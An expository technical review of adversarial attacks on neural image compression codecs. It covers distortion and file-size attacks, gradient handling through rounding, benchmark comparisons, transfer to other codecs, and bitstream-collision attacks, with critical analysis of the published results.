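A plain grey image, (0.5, 0.5), has a latent of 0 and takes 1.58 bits to encode. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.125 can change it to (0.625, 0.375), which has a latent of 5 and takes 6.58 bits, about four times as many. The decoder reproduces the altered image perfectly, so nothing in the picture shows that the file has grown.

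A hyperprior could limit the increase by using side information to assign higher probabilities to larger latents in this image. With probabilities of (3/4)^|k|/7, for example, a latent of 5 would take 4.88 bits, but a latent of 0 would take 2.81. An attacker can therefore enlarge a file by pushing the latents to unlikely values or by corrupting the side information so that the codec assigns high probabilities to the wrong values.

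### Standards and access to the weights

Neural codecs have an international standard, but there is little evidence of everyday use. JPEG, the committee behind the familiar photo format, began the JPEG AI project in January 2019, and the core part appeared in 2025 as the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning. The committee says JPEG AI files are about 30% smaller than those of the best conventional standards at the same subjective quality. As a proof of concept, it has demonstrated real-time decoding of 4K images on a Huawei phone. It lists cloud storage, surveillance and autonomous vehicles as target uses.

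The standard has five parts. According to JPEG's work plan, ISO and ITU-T have both published the core coding system and the file format. ITU-T has also published the profiles and the reference software. ISO's versions of those two parts, and the conformance tests, have reached the publication stage but aren't out yet.

The committee is still working on making different devices reconstruct exactly the same image. SIGMM Records' *About Antonio Pinheiro*, a page with the committee's meeting reports, says that by July 2026 the project had converted all the convolutional layers of one encoder to integer arithmetic, but other components remained. The committee has also begun a systematic evaluation of JPEG AI's picture quality and how much computation it needs.

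A public standard makes whitebox access more plausible than it is for most classifiers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume whitebox access for this reason in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, as do Sui, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations*. The assumption is safer for the decoder than for the encoder, because the core part of JPEG AI specifies the format of the compressed data and how to decode it, but lets manufacturers build their own encoders. An attacker would then have to attack the public reference encoder and hope that the adversarial image also works on the manufacturer's encoder.

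### What the attacker optimises instead of a label

Write C(x) for the image that comes out after compression and decoding. An attacker who wants to damage the decoded picture solves

maximise D(x, C(x + δ)), subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

This is the fixed-budget problem with distortion in place of the classifier's loss. The attacker also has to decide which two images D compares. Kurihara and Sun tried three pairs:

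- the original image and the decoded adversarial image, as in the formula;
- the adversarial image and its own decoded version;
- the decoded original and the decoded adversarial image.

Kurihara and Sun found that maximising the difference between the adversarial image and its own decoded version was always the weakest attack objective. But in *NIC-RobustBench*, a benchmark of attacks on codecs, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026) found that the same objective did the most damage, especially when they applied it only to brightness. The two groups tested different codecs and measured damage differently. Kurihara and Sun compare the decoded image with the original, while one of Bychkov and colleagues' scores compares it with the adversarial image, which favours an attack that maximises that difference.

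An attacker who wants a larger file replaces distortion with the bit cost:

maximise R(x + δ) = −Σi log2 p(ŷi | ẑ) − Σj log2 p(ẑj), subject to the same limits.

Here ŷ and ẑ are computed from the altered image. The first sum is the rate for the latent, and the second is the rate for the side information. With a factorized prior, only the first sum remains, and it doesn't depend on ẑ.

Wu and colleagues combine the two aims by maximising

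γr·R(x + δ) + γd·D(x + δ),

where D(x + δ) is the distortion in the decoded image and the attacker chooses both weights. Setting γr to 1 and γd to a negative number asks for a larger file with a faithful picture, much like the result in the toy codec.

Many codecs use a separate network for each compression level, and an attacker may not know which one will process the image. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the objectives for all the levels, giving more weight to those where the attack has made the least progress. This resembles Expectation over Transformation, which averages over a classifier's random choices, except that the weights change as the attack runs.

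The third aim is a particular result. To make the decoder show a chosen target image t, the attacker solves

minimise ‖C(x + δ) − t‖², subject to the same limits.

Making a codec output a chosen image is much harder than making a classifier output a chosen label. *Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that a codec normally returns almost exactly what it receives. If C(x) is close to x, the gradient points from the original towards the target, and PGD moves each pixel that way until the change reaches the budget. In the toy codec, an attacker who starts from (0.5, 0.5) and aims for (0.9, 0.1) ends at (0.625, 0.375). The decoder returns that image, which is still far from the target.

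To get further, the attack has to find inputs that the codec no longer reproduces closely, where small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. Liang and colleagues report that the regions containing such inputs are narrow. Large steps help PGD reach one but can also carry it back out, so they use large steps early and smaller ones later. Ordinary PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack were enough for 28 by 28 pixel images, but PGD with its usual step sizes failed on 768 by 512 photographs.

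The attacker may instead want a chosen bitstream, so that two different images produce the same compressed file. The rounded latents then have to match in every position. A simple objective is to minimise the distance between the encoder's output for x + δ and the target's rounded latent k. Another is

Σi (|yi − ki| − ½)⁺,

which penalises only the values that are more than half a unit away and would therefore round to the wrong integer. With a hyperprior, the side information has to match as well.

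An attacker may also want to mislead a classifier that receives the decoded image. The objective is then the classifier's loss, with the codec treated as an extra layer in front of the classifier.

### An attack with no finishing line

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. Damage to a decoded image and growth in file size are matters of degree, with no such point of success. PGD is still easy to apply because it tries to maximize damage within a perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes failure, so the evaluator must first define failure. The definition could be a PSNR below 25 dB, for example, but a different threshold would give different distances and perhaps a different ranking of codecs.

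Success in attacking an image compression model is usually a matter of degree. For example, an attack that tries to copy a target image can come more or less close to it. The exception is an attack that tries to produce a matching bitstream, which fails unless every bit agrees.

Robust accuracy has no direct equivalent either, so researchers report how much the output got worse. Bychkov and colleagues use two scores. For PSNR these are

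Δ = PSNR(x, x′) − PSNR(C(x), C(x′))

δ-score = PSNR(x, C(x)) − PSNR(x′, C(x′)),

where x′ is the adversarial image. Suppose the original and adversarial images are 35 dB apart before compression and 22 dB apart afterwards. Then Δ is 13 dB, which means the codec amplified the change. A negative Δ would mean it had suppressed some of it. The δ-score shows how much worse the codec reproduces the adversarial image than the original, but says nothing about how visible the attacker's change was.

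Kurihara and Sun also use the rate-distortion cost, which combines damage and file size into one number. This works for comparing attacks on one codec but is a poor way to compare quality levels. The weight on distortion, λ, is about 50 times larger at level 8 than at level 2, so the same loss of PSNR counts far more at level 8.

### Getting a gradient through the rounding

Small changes to a latent usually leave its rounded value the same, so the true gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) describes audio codecs that replace each group of latents with the nearest entry in a learned list, which also gives backpropagation no useful gradient.

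Training a codec also requires a gradient through rounding, so codec designers had to solve this problem before anyone attacked their networks. Their most common method is to add random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 during training instead of rounding. Adding noise causes errors of about the same size as rounding but has a slope of 1. Another method, the straight-through estimator, rounds as usual on the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity on the backward pass. An attacker can use either method, or skip rounding and work on the unrounded latent. Sui and colleagues use a smooth approximation of rounding that Shin and Song had developed to make adversarial images that survive ordinary JPEG compression.

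These methods can give different gradients. Suppose an attack on the toy codec's file size starts at the random point (0.505, 0.495), where y = 0.2. The table shows the slope of the bit cost with respect to y at this starting point and at y = 1.2, after the latent has grown.

| Treatment of rounding | Slope at y = 0.2 | Slope at y = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rounding | 0 | 0 |
| Added noise | +1 in 70% of draws, −1 in 30% | +1 |
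| Straight-through | 0 | +1 |
| No rounding | +1 | +1 |

The straight-through method fails at first because it evaluates the slope of the cost at the rounded value, 0. The cost has its minimum there, at a corner, where software normally assigns a slope of zero. Adding noise gives the right direction on average but sometimes the wrong one, so averaging several draws helps. Without rounding, the attack moves in the right direction from the first step. With sign steps of 0.025 per pixel, y rises to 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2, and the budget stops it at 5.

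Without rounding, the estimated file size can rise while the real file stays the same size, as happens when y goes from 0.2 to 0.45. However the attacker finds the change, the evaluator has to measure the result with real rounding and, ideally, a real compressed file.

The straight-through method is the same technique as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attack on classifiers with masked gradients. In those classifiers, the step that blocked the gradient was often the defence itself, and the attacker had to work out a substitute. In a codec, the step is rounding, which is an ordinary part of compression, and the training code already contains a substitute. An attack that fails because it used the true gradient of rounding is therefore not a test of the codec's robustness.

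When someone adds a defence to a codec, BPDA can be used for its original purpose of attacking defences. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses it as an adaptive attack on a defence that an earlier study had tested only against attacks that did not account for the defence.

### Which parts of the two attacks survive

PGD needs the fewest changes. Kurihara and Sun start from a random point within 0.03 of each pixel's original value, take 40 sign steps of 0.01 and clip after each one. The 0.03 limit alone keeps the PSNR between the adversarial image and the original at 30 dB or higher. Wu and colleagues start from the unaltered image and use an L2 budget. They start counting steps only when the change first reaches the limit, so that the attack runs for the same number of steps at full budget on every codec.

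The random start matters more for some codec objectives than it does for classifiers. If the attack maximizes the squared difference between the decoded original and the decoded adversarial image, that difference is at its minimum of zero when the two inputs are identical. The gradient there is also zero, so PGD can't move away from the original image without a random start.

Less of the Carlini and Wagner attack carries over. Sui and colleagues keep a distance penalty but combine it with an L∞ limit. The penalty is meant to discourage low-frequency changes, which people notice more easily than changes in fine detail. But if their description of the frequency filter is taken literally, it would penalise changes in fine detail instead. They fix the penalty's weight at 100 rather than searching for it as Carlini and Wagner do for c, a method that needs each trial to end in a clear success or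 failure.

| Component | Purpose in classifier attacks | Counterpart in codec attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | keeps the change small | optional; Sui and colleagues use one with a fixed weight, alongside an L∞ limit |
| Projection | returns the image to the budget | the same for L∞; Wu and colleagues shrink the change for L2 |
| Margin loss | gives the label condition a slope | none for damage or file size, where the attacker optimises distortion or bits directly; for a chosen bitstream, the half-unit penalty on latents could play this role |
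| Search over c | finds the smallest change that flips the label | none in the attacks above; the attacker sets the weights, and a search would need a threshold for success |
| Random start | reduces dependence on one starting point | the same in PGD, and essential when the objective compares two decoded images |

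## How much can a small change damage the decoded image or enlarge the file?

Published attacks can turn a decoded photograph into noise or make its file more than 50 times as large. These results come from the most vulnerable combinations of codec and quality level, and the attackers had full access to the model weights.

Most of the studies use the same six codecs from CompressAI, a public library of trained models, but under different names. From the simplest to the most elaborate, they are:

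- Factorized, which uses fixed probabilities for the latent.
- Hyperprior, which adds side information that sets how widely the probabilities spread.
- Mean-scale hyperprior, whose side information also sets where they centre.
- Context, which also predicts each latent value from those already decoded.
- Anchor, which keeps Context's entropy model but has a deeper encoder and decoder.
- Attention, which adds attention modules to Anchor.

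Each codec has several quality levels, numbered from 1, which gives the smallest files, up to 8. The usual test set is Kodak, which has 24 photographs of 768 by 512 pixels.

### Damage under a threshold

Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, adapted the iterated sign method and the Carlini and Wagner attack to codecs. Both versions are designed to increase the difference between the decoded original and the decoded adversarial image. Chen and Ma found severe distortion regardless of the codec's architecture, training loss or quality level.

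They also designed an attack for codecs, the fast threshold-constrained distortion attack (FTDA). Wu and colleagues, whose own attack follows a similar practice, print the two-part objective in roughly this form:

if ‖δ‖ > ε: minimise ‖δ‖; otherwise: maximise the distortion.

Only one part of the loss applies at a time, so the attacker doesn't need a constant c to balance the parts. The attack doesn't use projection either. When the change exceeds the threshold, ordinary gradient steps shrink it until it is back under, and then the attack on the picture resumes.

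Bychkov and colleagues found that the two strongest attacks on most codecs were FTDA and a version of MADC that follows the signs of the gradient while limiting the visible change. FTDA was much weaker on Anchor, where the sign-based attacks did well, but clearly stronger on QRes-VAE, a codec with several layers of latents. They suggest that discarding the gradient's size speeds up the attack on some codecs and makes it inaccurate on others. As with classifiers, one attack is not enough to test every model.

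The amplification score Δ from the previous section also comes from Chen and Ma. It compares two decoded images, so the losses that the codec causes in any picture largely cancel out. Some later studies instead compare the decoded adversarial image with the untouched original, so they count ordinary compression loss as damage.

### From visible changes to nearly invisible ones

Sui and colleagues attacked four of the codecs on the Kodak images, with L∞ budgets of 32 and 64 levels out of 255. Tests of classifiers commonly use 8. They don't state the number of steps. At the smaller budget, the decoded adversarial images had an average PSNR of 5.9 dB on Context, compared with 35.2 dB for unaltered images. A plain mid-grey image would score higher, at least 6.0 dB, because none of its pixels can be wrong by more than half the pixel range. On Hyperprior, the least damaged codec, the average was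 12.1 dB.

The adversarial images had a PSNR of only 20 to 22 dB against the originals at the smaller budget and 15 to 18 dB at the larger, although Sui and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible. At 21.4 dB, the typical pixel value is off by about 22 levels. Their frequency penalty made the changes less visible. On Anchor at the smaller budget, it raised the similarity (MS-SSIM) between the adversarial and original images from 0.83 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. The experiment is good evidence that a codec can fail completely, but the changes were large enough to make it poor evidence that an invisible change can cause such a failure.

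Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025), in *T-MLA*, used much smaller changes. They apply a wavelet transform, which splits the image into a coarse version and three layers of detail, from fine to coarse. Each number in a detail layer measures a local difference in brightness. The attack replaces such a number, w, with

w′ = sign(w) · log( e^|w| + n ),

where n is the noise that the attacker optimises. For small n, this shifts w by about n·e^(−|w|), so faint texture changes more than strong edges. With n = 0.03, a coefficient of 0.01 moves by 0.029, one of 0.5 by 0.018 and one of 2 by only 0.004. Taken literally, the formula leaves a coefficient of exactly zero unchanged, which would keep perfectly flat areas clean.

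The attack doesn't seek the greatest possible damage. For most of the codecs tested, it minimises

|PSNR(x, C(x′)) − 25| + |PSNR(x, x′) − 55| + a penalty on the noise,

so it looks for an adversarial image 55 dB from the original that decodes to 25 dB. For Attention, the input target is 50 dB. The basic noise limit is 0.03, and finer layers get larger limits. Attacking one Kodak image on Anchor takes about 20 minutes, or roughly 48,000 iterations at the speed that Kalmykov and colleagues report.

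The T-MLA paper's abstract says that T-MLA is harder to see than PGD-style attacks at comparable success, but the results don't support the claim of comparable success. The table compares attacks on Anchor. One is the PGD attack from *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which uses 40 sign steps of 0.01 and an L∞ budget of 0.03. Both PSNR columns measure distance from the original image, and all figures are averages.

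| Attack on Anchor | Images | Adversarial image | Decoded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, budget 32/255, middle quality | Kodak | 21.7 dB | 5.5 dB |
| Zhu and colleagues, PGD, quality 5 | not specified | about 30 dB | about 13.5 dB |
| Kalmykov and colleagues, PGD | Kodak, CLIC and DIV2K | 40.2 dB | 8.9 dB |
| Kalmykov and colleagues, Auto-PGD | Kodak | 42.1 dB | 25.2 dB |
| Kalmykov and colleagues, T-MLA | Kodak, CLIC and DIV2K | 55.8 dB | 25.0 dB |

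PGD did far more damage than T-MLA but made a more visible change, as their different goals would suggest. The Auto-PGD row gives a fairer comparison, because Auto-PGD did about as much damage as T-MLA, with an adversarial image 14 dB farther from the original. But Auto-PGD's settings may have been poor, because it is usually stronger than ordinary PGD and here did much less damage with a change of similar size. A better test would reduce PGD's budget until the decoded images reached 25 dB.

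Kalmykov and colleagues also report a drop of 25 to 30 dB in reconstruction quality, which appears to be the gap between the last two columns. Much of that gap is ordinary compression loss, because Anchor reproduces even unaltered Kodak images at no more than about 37 dB at quality 6. A harmless change of 55.8 dB would therefore still leave a gap of about 19 dB. The attack itself probably accounts for no more than 12 dB.

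The two PGD rows are also inconsistent. Kalmykov and colleagues' attack used a much smaller change than Zhu and colleagues' and did more damage. The images and perhaps the quality levels differed, but Zhu and colleagues' 40 coarse steps may also have stopped far short of the worst case. Another of their results suggests this too. When they made adversarial images with a single FGSM step to try on another codec, Anchor itself decoded them at 8.5 dB, worse than under their 40-step PGD. When one step does more damage than many, it is a warning sign that the iterated attack is weak, unless the single step used a larger budget.

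Zhu and colleagues report damage as a percentage of the original PSNR, with a maximum of 61.55%. These percentages are misleading because decibels are logarithmic. Halving a PSNR of 30 dB makes the squared error about 32 times as large, while halving one of 40 dB makes it 100 times as large. Still, the attacks seem to do more damage to high-quality codecs, which preserve more of the perturbation along with more of the image's detail. PGD lowered PSNR by 11 to 12% at quality 2 and by 21 to 62% at the higher quality levels.

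The damage also depends on the image. Kalmykov and colleagues found that smoother Kodak photographs lost more visual quality under T-MLA, with correlations of −0.63 on Anchor and −0.68 on LIC-TCM, a codec that combines transformer and convolutional layers. The correlation was only −0.24 on the CLIC and DIV2K photographs, so smoothness only weakly predicts which images are vulnerable.

### Enlarging the file

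Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MALICE*, tried to enlarge the file instead. They maximised the entropy model's predicted bit count, which has a gradient, unlike the actual file length.

Each step of the attack moves every pixel value by 0.004, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the total change then has an L2 length above 30, the attack scales it back to 30, and then it clips the pixels to the valid range. For a Kodak image, a length of 30 is a root-mean-square change of about 7 levels per pixel value, or a PSNR of about 31 dB. The attack runs for up to 600 iterations and stops early if the predicted file size hasn't grown for 20 iterations.

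The largest average increase in file size was on Context at quality 1, where the 24 images went from 0.11 to 6.2 bits per pixel, a factor of 56.3. At those rates, a file grows from about 5.5 kilobytes to about 306. The decoded images hardly changed, with an average PSNR of 28.1 dB before and after. Liu and colleagues also show a fortyfold increase for a single image on Context at quality 6, where the average factor was 17.1.

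Random noise of the same size enlarged the files by at most 38%, and by 1% on Context at quality 1. The attack's effect therefore comes from the direction of the change, as it does with classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues attacked the same six codecs with the PGD attack above, aimed at file size, and with a method they call FGSM. Their FGSM repeats steps of 0.0001 until the change passes 7/255, which takes at least 275 steps. The table shows how many times larger the average file became at quality 2, and the highest average that Liu and colleagues found at any quality level.

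| Codec | Liu and colleagues, quality 2 | Zhu and colleagues, FGSM | Zhu and colleagues, PGD | Liu and colleagues, highest (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 1.71 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 2.54 (6) |
| Hyperprior | 3.96 | 3.28 | 2.62 | 6.56 (6) |
| Mean-scale hyperprior | 3.51 | 2.79 | 2.48 | 32.74 (5) |
| Context | 32.17 | 18.95 | 19.15 | 56.33 (1) |
| Anchor | 7.60 | 3.57 | 3.04 | 30.13 (4) |
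| Attention | 3.18 | 2.35 | 2.27 | 8.62 (6) |

The two studies largely agree on which codecs are easiest to inflate, but not on how much the files grow. Unlike an L∞ limit, Liu and colleagues' L2 limit lets the attack make larger changes where they add the most bits. Liu and colleagues also allowed up to 15 times as many steps as Zhu and colleagues' PGD. Either difference could explain the gap on Context, so 19 is not an upper limit for that codec.

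A larger factor doesn't always mean a larger file. On Context, the factor of 56 at quality 1 adds about 6 bits per pixel, while the factor of 17 at quality 6 adds about 14. The largest files came from Mean-scale hyperprior at quality 5, at 21.7 bits per pixel, which is only about 10% less than the 24 an uncompressed colour image takes.

An attack on either image quality or file size often affects both. When Zhu and colleagues used PGD to damage the decoded image, files shrank at quality 2 on all six codecs but grew by as much as 2.6 times at quality 8. When Liu and colleagues attacked file size on Anchor at quality 6, the quality of the decoded images fell from 36.7 to 20.9 dB, although the attack was not designed to damage them.

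### Choosing both kinds of damage

Wu and colleagues use a weighted sum to control the balance between bit cost and distortion. Their specific-ratio attack assumes that the attacker knows the quality level. They ran it on the Kodak images against eight codecs at six quality levels each, with six pairs of weights ranging from bits alone to distortion alone. They took 64 Adam steps after the change first reached the limit.

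They set that limit to 0.001 in what they call the averaged L2 norm. If this means the mean squared change, it corresponds to 30 dB, close to the limits of Liu and Zhu. If it means the square root of that average, the typical change is a quarter of a level. The size of the effects makes the first reading more likely.

Distortion and file growth didn't rise together across the codecs. Averaged over all quality levels and weights, Factorized had the worst distortion of the eight, but its files grew by only 0.3 bits per pixel. Files from a transformer codec by Zou and colleagues grew by 12.5 bits per pixel, even though it had the least distortion. On two other codecs, distortion was greatest when the attack was also designed to enlarge the file, so testing only attacks designed to increase distortion would have understated the risk.

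Attacks on file size affected large areas of the picture, whereas attacks on distortion severely damaged small areas. An average PSNR can hide this difference, because a picture with one ruined patch may score the same as one with mild noise everywhere.

These averages can't be compared with the factors in the table above because Wu and colleagues report added bits instead of ratios and average over attacks with different goals. Even within one codec, the standard deviation is often nearly as large as the average.

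### What the attacker has to know

All the results so far assume that the attacker has the model's weights, which is more plausible with a public standard such as JPEG AI. An attacker also benefits from knowing the quality level, which is harder to find out when a service adjusts it to the available bandwidth. To test an attack without this knowledge, Wu and colleagues made one adversarial image for all six levels. The table compares the average damage from this attack and their first one. The squared error is evidently on the 0 to 255 scale.

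| Codec | Added bits per pixel, level known | Added bits, level unknown | Added squared error, level known | Added squared error, level unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2,158 | 119 |
| Context | 8.52 | 1.16 | 649 | 72 |
| Attention | 1.53 | 0.50 | 434 | 96 |
| Cai and colleagues | 7.64 | 5.25 | 311 | 137 |
| Zou and colleagues | 12.50 | 1.43 | 180 | 76 |

When the attacker didn't know the quality level, the attack lost most of its effect on four of the five codecs. Files from the codec by Cai and colleagues still grew by 5.25 bits per pixel. That codec uses one set of weights for every quality level, which may explain why one attack image works against all of them. This design is convenient for real products, so the protection that an unknown quality level provides may not last.

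### Images in whole numbers

Saving an image in an ordinary file rounds its pixels to whole values, which may erase a very small perturbation. At the 55.8 dB that Kalmykov and colleagues report for Anchor, the typical change is about 0.4 of a pixel level. Rounding restores the original value wherever the change was less than half a level and turns most of the larger changes into a full level. Their algorithm clips the image to the valid range but doesn't round it, so the attack might be much weaker on a saved file.

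Carlini and Wagner repaired their attacks on classifiers after rounding. Someone attacking a codec could likewise include rounding in the search, though the change might have to be slightly larger. Rounding is a much smaller obstacle to the attacks by Liu and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, which allowed changes of up to about 7 levels.

### Transfer between codecs

An attacker without the target model's weights can make adversarial images on another codec and hope they also work on the target. Liu and colleagues built a substitute that imitates JPEG. Its first layers compute JPEG's frequency transform and apply JPEG's table of rounding steps, so only the entropy model needs training. They made five versions of the substitute with different tables and reported the best result for each target.

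The largest average increase in file size was by a factor of 1.95, on Context at quality 6. Random noise of the same size enlarged the files there by a factor of 1.36, so part of the increase didn't require an attack. Liu and colleagues chose their substitute model because it was fast, and they expect one closer to the target to do better, so their result is a lower limit on what transfer can achieve.

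Bychkov and colleagues tested whether adversarial images made to reduce picture quality in one neural codec also worked on others. The attacks transferred strongly between versions of the same codec at different bitrates, especially from lower to higher bitrates. Some images also transferred between codecs with different designs, including to JPEG AI. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that an attack made for one quality level lost much of its effect at the others. Both findings can be true, because an attack may lose most of its strength and still do noticeable harm.

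Attacks can transfer even to codecs that aren't neural networks. Zhu and colleagues made images with one FGSM step on Context at quality 2 and compressed them with H.266, a conventional video standard that also handles still images. H.266 files grew from 0.04 to 0.15 bits per pixel, a larger factor than on Context itself. In a test aimed at picture quality, H.266 files grew from 0.66 to 2.4 bits per pixel, while PSNR fell only from 46 to 43.6 dB. Any codec that preserves noise needs extra bits to encode it. The high PSNR may mean only that H.266 reproduced the altered image faithfully, since an output that still contained a 30 dB perturbation couldn't have a PSNR of 43.6 dB against the original.

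### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker who can run the codec but has no substitute model can still try many altered images and compare the results. Bychkov and colleagues adapted two such methods, Square Attack and NES, from attacks on classifiers. NES estimates the gradient from the codec's outputs at random nearby points. Both methods caused negligible damage with 10,000 queries per image.

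That is reassuring about these two attacks but is limited evidence about query attacks in general. A Kodak image has about 1.2 million pixel values, 384 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so random search has far more directions to explore. Bychkov and colleagues know of no query attack designed for codecs and call the problem open. Earlier defences for classifiers also looked strong until someone designed an attack against them.

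### Who would use these attacks?

Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker who fills a device's storage or uses up its bandwidth. An attacker who only wants large files can upload random noise, which compresses badly with any codec. An adversarial image is useful when the picture has to look normal, for example to get past a person or a filter that would reject noise. The attack works only if the victim compresses the image after the attacker has changed it.

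A damaged picture may also mislead another model that takes it as input. Bychkov and colleagues tested classification, object detection and depth estimation on decoded images and averaged the results over several attacks. For most codecs, the scores changed only slightly, some up and some down, but classification accuracy fell by 18.7 percentage points with the high-bitrate version of QRes-VAE. These attacks targeted picture quality, so an attack that targeted the classifier's loss could do more harm.

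Bychkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG AI produced severe artefacts on ordinary photographs. Some of these artefacts resembled the results of an attack, so searching for adversarial images is also a way to find faults that users could meet by accident.

### Video codecs

The same approach has been applied to learned video compression. Liu and colleagues mention 2022 work by Chang and colleagues, who attacked learned video codecs and the classifiers that receive the decoded video. Wu and colleagues describe a study of combined attacks on file size and picture quality in three video codecs. The study centred on the group of pictures, a run of frames that the codec compresses together. Within a group, a codec usually predicts frames from others it has already decoded, so damage to one frame can spread to those that depend on it. Still-image codecs have no such dependence, so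 the figures for photographs cannot be used to estimate the damage to a video.

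## Can two different-looking images be made to compress to the same bits?

Two different-looking images can be made to compress to the same bits, at least on two early types of neural codec at low quality settings. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) took pairs of unrelated images and altered one until its compressed file matched the other's bit for bit. They call this a bitstream collision. The altered image looks like a heavily noised version of the original, but its file decodes to the other image.

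### Why images have to share files

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 1,572,864 bits uncompressed. If a codec shrinks every such image to 10,000 bits or fewer, then on average more than 2 to the power of 1,560,000 images must compress to the same file. Lossy compression is useful because images that share a file normally look alike.

The two-pixel codec from the earlier section can compress two very different images to the same bits. Its latent is 20·(x1 − x2), so a black image, (0, 0), and a white one, (1, 1), both have a latent of 0. They get the same file, which decodes to mid-grey. Training discourages such errors on the kinds of image a codec learns from, but does not rule them out on the vast number of other images.

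JPEG limits how different two images with the same compressed file can be, because its frequency transform preserves distances. Each pair of matching frequency values can differ by at most one rounding step, so the pixels can't be far apart unless the steps are very coarse. The limit is looser for colour detail, which JPEG often averages before the transform. Learned encoders don't guarantee such a limit.

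### When a shared file does harm

A collision matters when someone treats the compressed file as proof of what the original picture showed. Madden and colleagues are most concerned about digital signatures, digital IDs and blockchains, where a program may compress an image and then compute a short fingerprint of the result, called a hash. An attacker could show someone a harmless picture, have them sign the hash of its compressed file, and later present the colliding picture as the one they signed. A dishonest signer could also use a collision to deny having signed the real picture.

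Both uses depend on someone trusting the uncompressed image. Anyone who decodes the file sees the target picture, so a signer who checks the decoded version would notice the swap. Hashing the original pixels would also prevent the attack. The attack has not been demonstrated on a working signature system, and the only illustration is a diagram of how one might fail.

Perceptual hashes have a similar weakness. These are fingerprints that should stay the same when an image changes slightly, so that a service can recognise copies of known pictures. The blog Educated Guesswork shows two pictures that look nothing alike but have the same value under NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. A collision in a codec is more surprising, because a compressed image is much longer than a perceptual hash and has to contain enough information to rebuild the picture.

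### Why ordinary gradient attacks fail

Call the image to be altered the source and the image whose file it should match the target. The attacker would like to minimise the difference between the two files, but rounding and arithmetic coding give that difference no useful gradient. Madden and colleagues skip both steps and minimise

‖E(x) − E(t)‖,

where E is the encoder's output before rounding, t is the target and x starts at the source. A small distance doesn't guarantee a match. Latents of 4.9 and 5.1 both round to 5, while 5.4 and 5.6 are just as close together and round to different integers. The attack therefore compresses x after every step and compares the real files.

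PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack largely failed at this objective. Either the loss stopped falling before the files matched, or the image came to look like the target, which makes the collision worthless. The second failure happened because codecs work locally. When Madden and colleagues edited one patch of the input, the decoded image changed only in the corresponding patch and a few pixels around it. If the attack can change every pixel, each patch gradually comes to resemble the same patch of the target.

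For example, suppose an encoder averages three pixels in a column, the source is (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), and the target is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The gradient is the same for all three pixels, so gradient descent lowers them together until the source becomes identical to the target.

### Masked gradient descent

The attacker can fix this by setting most of the gradient to zero before each update. In the three-pixel example, an attacker who may change only the first pixel ends at (0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The average is again 0.6, but the other two pixels keep their source values. The total change is larger, with an L2 length of 0.6 instead of 0.35.

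Madden and colleagues call their method masked gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Start from the source image.
2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the two unrounded latents.
3. Keep the gradient in every third row of pixels and set it to zero everywhere else.
4. Update the image with the Adam optimiser, starting at a learning rate of 0.03 and changing it over the run.
5. Compress the result. Stop if the file is identical to the target's, and otherwise return to step 2.

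They chose the spacing by trial and error, and report that other masks would also work if they spread the changes over the whole image and leave it recognisable. They also tried adding a cosine similarity term, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. As printed, the term compares the altered image with the target image, which would make the two look more alike, but it presumably should compare their latents.

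The attack has no budget ε and no distance penalty. Stopping at the first match is the only thing that holds the distortion down.

### How often it worked

The tests used images from ImageNet, Kodak and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces), all resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The attack targeted the Hyperprior codec and two versions of the Factorized codec that differ in their activation functions. It ran for up to 5,000 iterations on Factorized and 20,000 on Hyperprior. The table gives the share of attacks that produced an identical file.

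| Quality level | Factorized, CelebA | Factorized, ImageNet | Factorized, Kodak | Hyperprior, CelebA | Hyperprior, ImageNet | Hyperprior, Kodak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% | 5% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% | 4% | 17% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 32% | 94% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both versions of Factorized had the same success rate in every cell. Hyperprior was harder to attack, probably because its side information also has to match. Higher quality levels produce longer files, so more bits have to match. Raising the quality is a limited defense, though, because on these images the neural codecs made smaller files than JPEG only below quality 5.

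No attack produced a collision in JPEG. This is expected from JPEG's design, because its transform is reversible, so only the target image has the target's frequency values before rounding.

Factorized and Hyperprior date from 2017 and 2018 and compress poorly by current standards. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, they need about 68% and 30% more bits than a common reference codec for the same picture quality, while the best codec listed, from 2026, needs about 20% fewer. Madden and colleagues chose small models because larger ones may need too much computation for practical use. Their results don't show whether an attacker can find collisions in codecs that predict each latent from its neighbours, as most newer ones do.

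PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack scored zero in every test, but the comparison with PGD wasn't fair. PGD had to keep every pixel change within 0.1, while masked gradient descent had no limit. When Madden and colleagues relaxed the limit until PGD succeeded 5% of the time, the similarity (MS-SSIM) between the altered image and its source fell to 0.02. This is good evidence that an attack on all pixels destroys the source image, but it doesn't show that PGD would fail if it used the same mask and had no limit on pixel changes.

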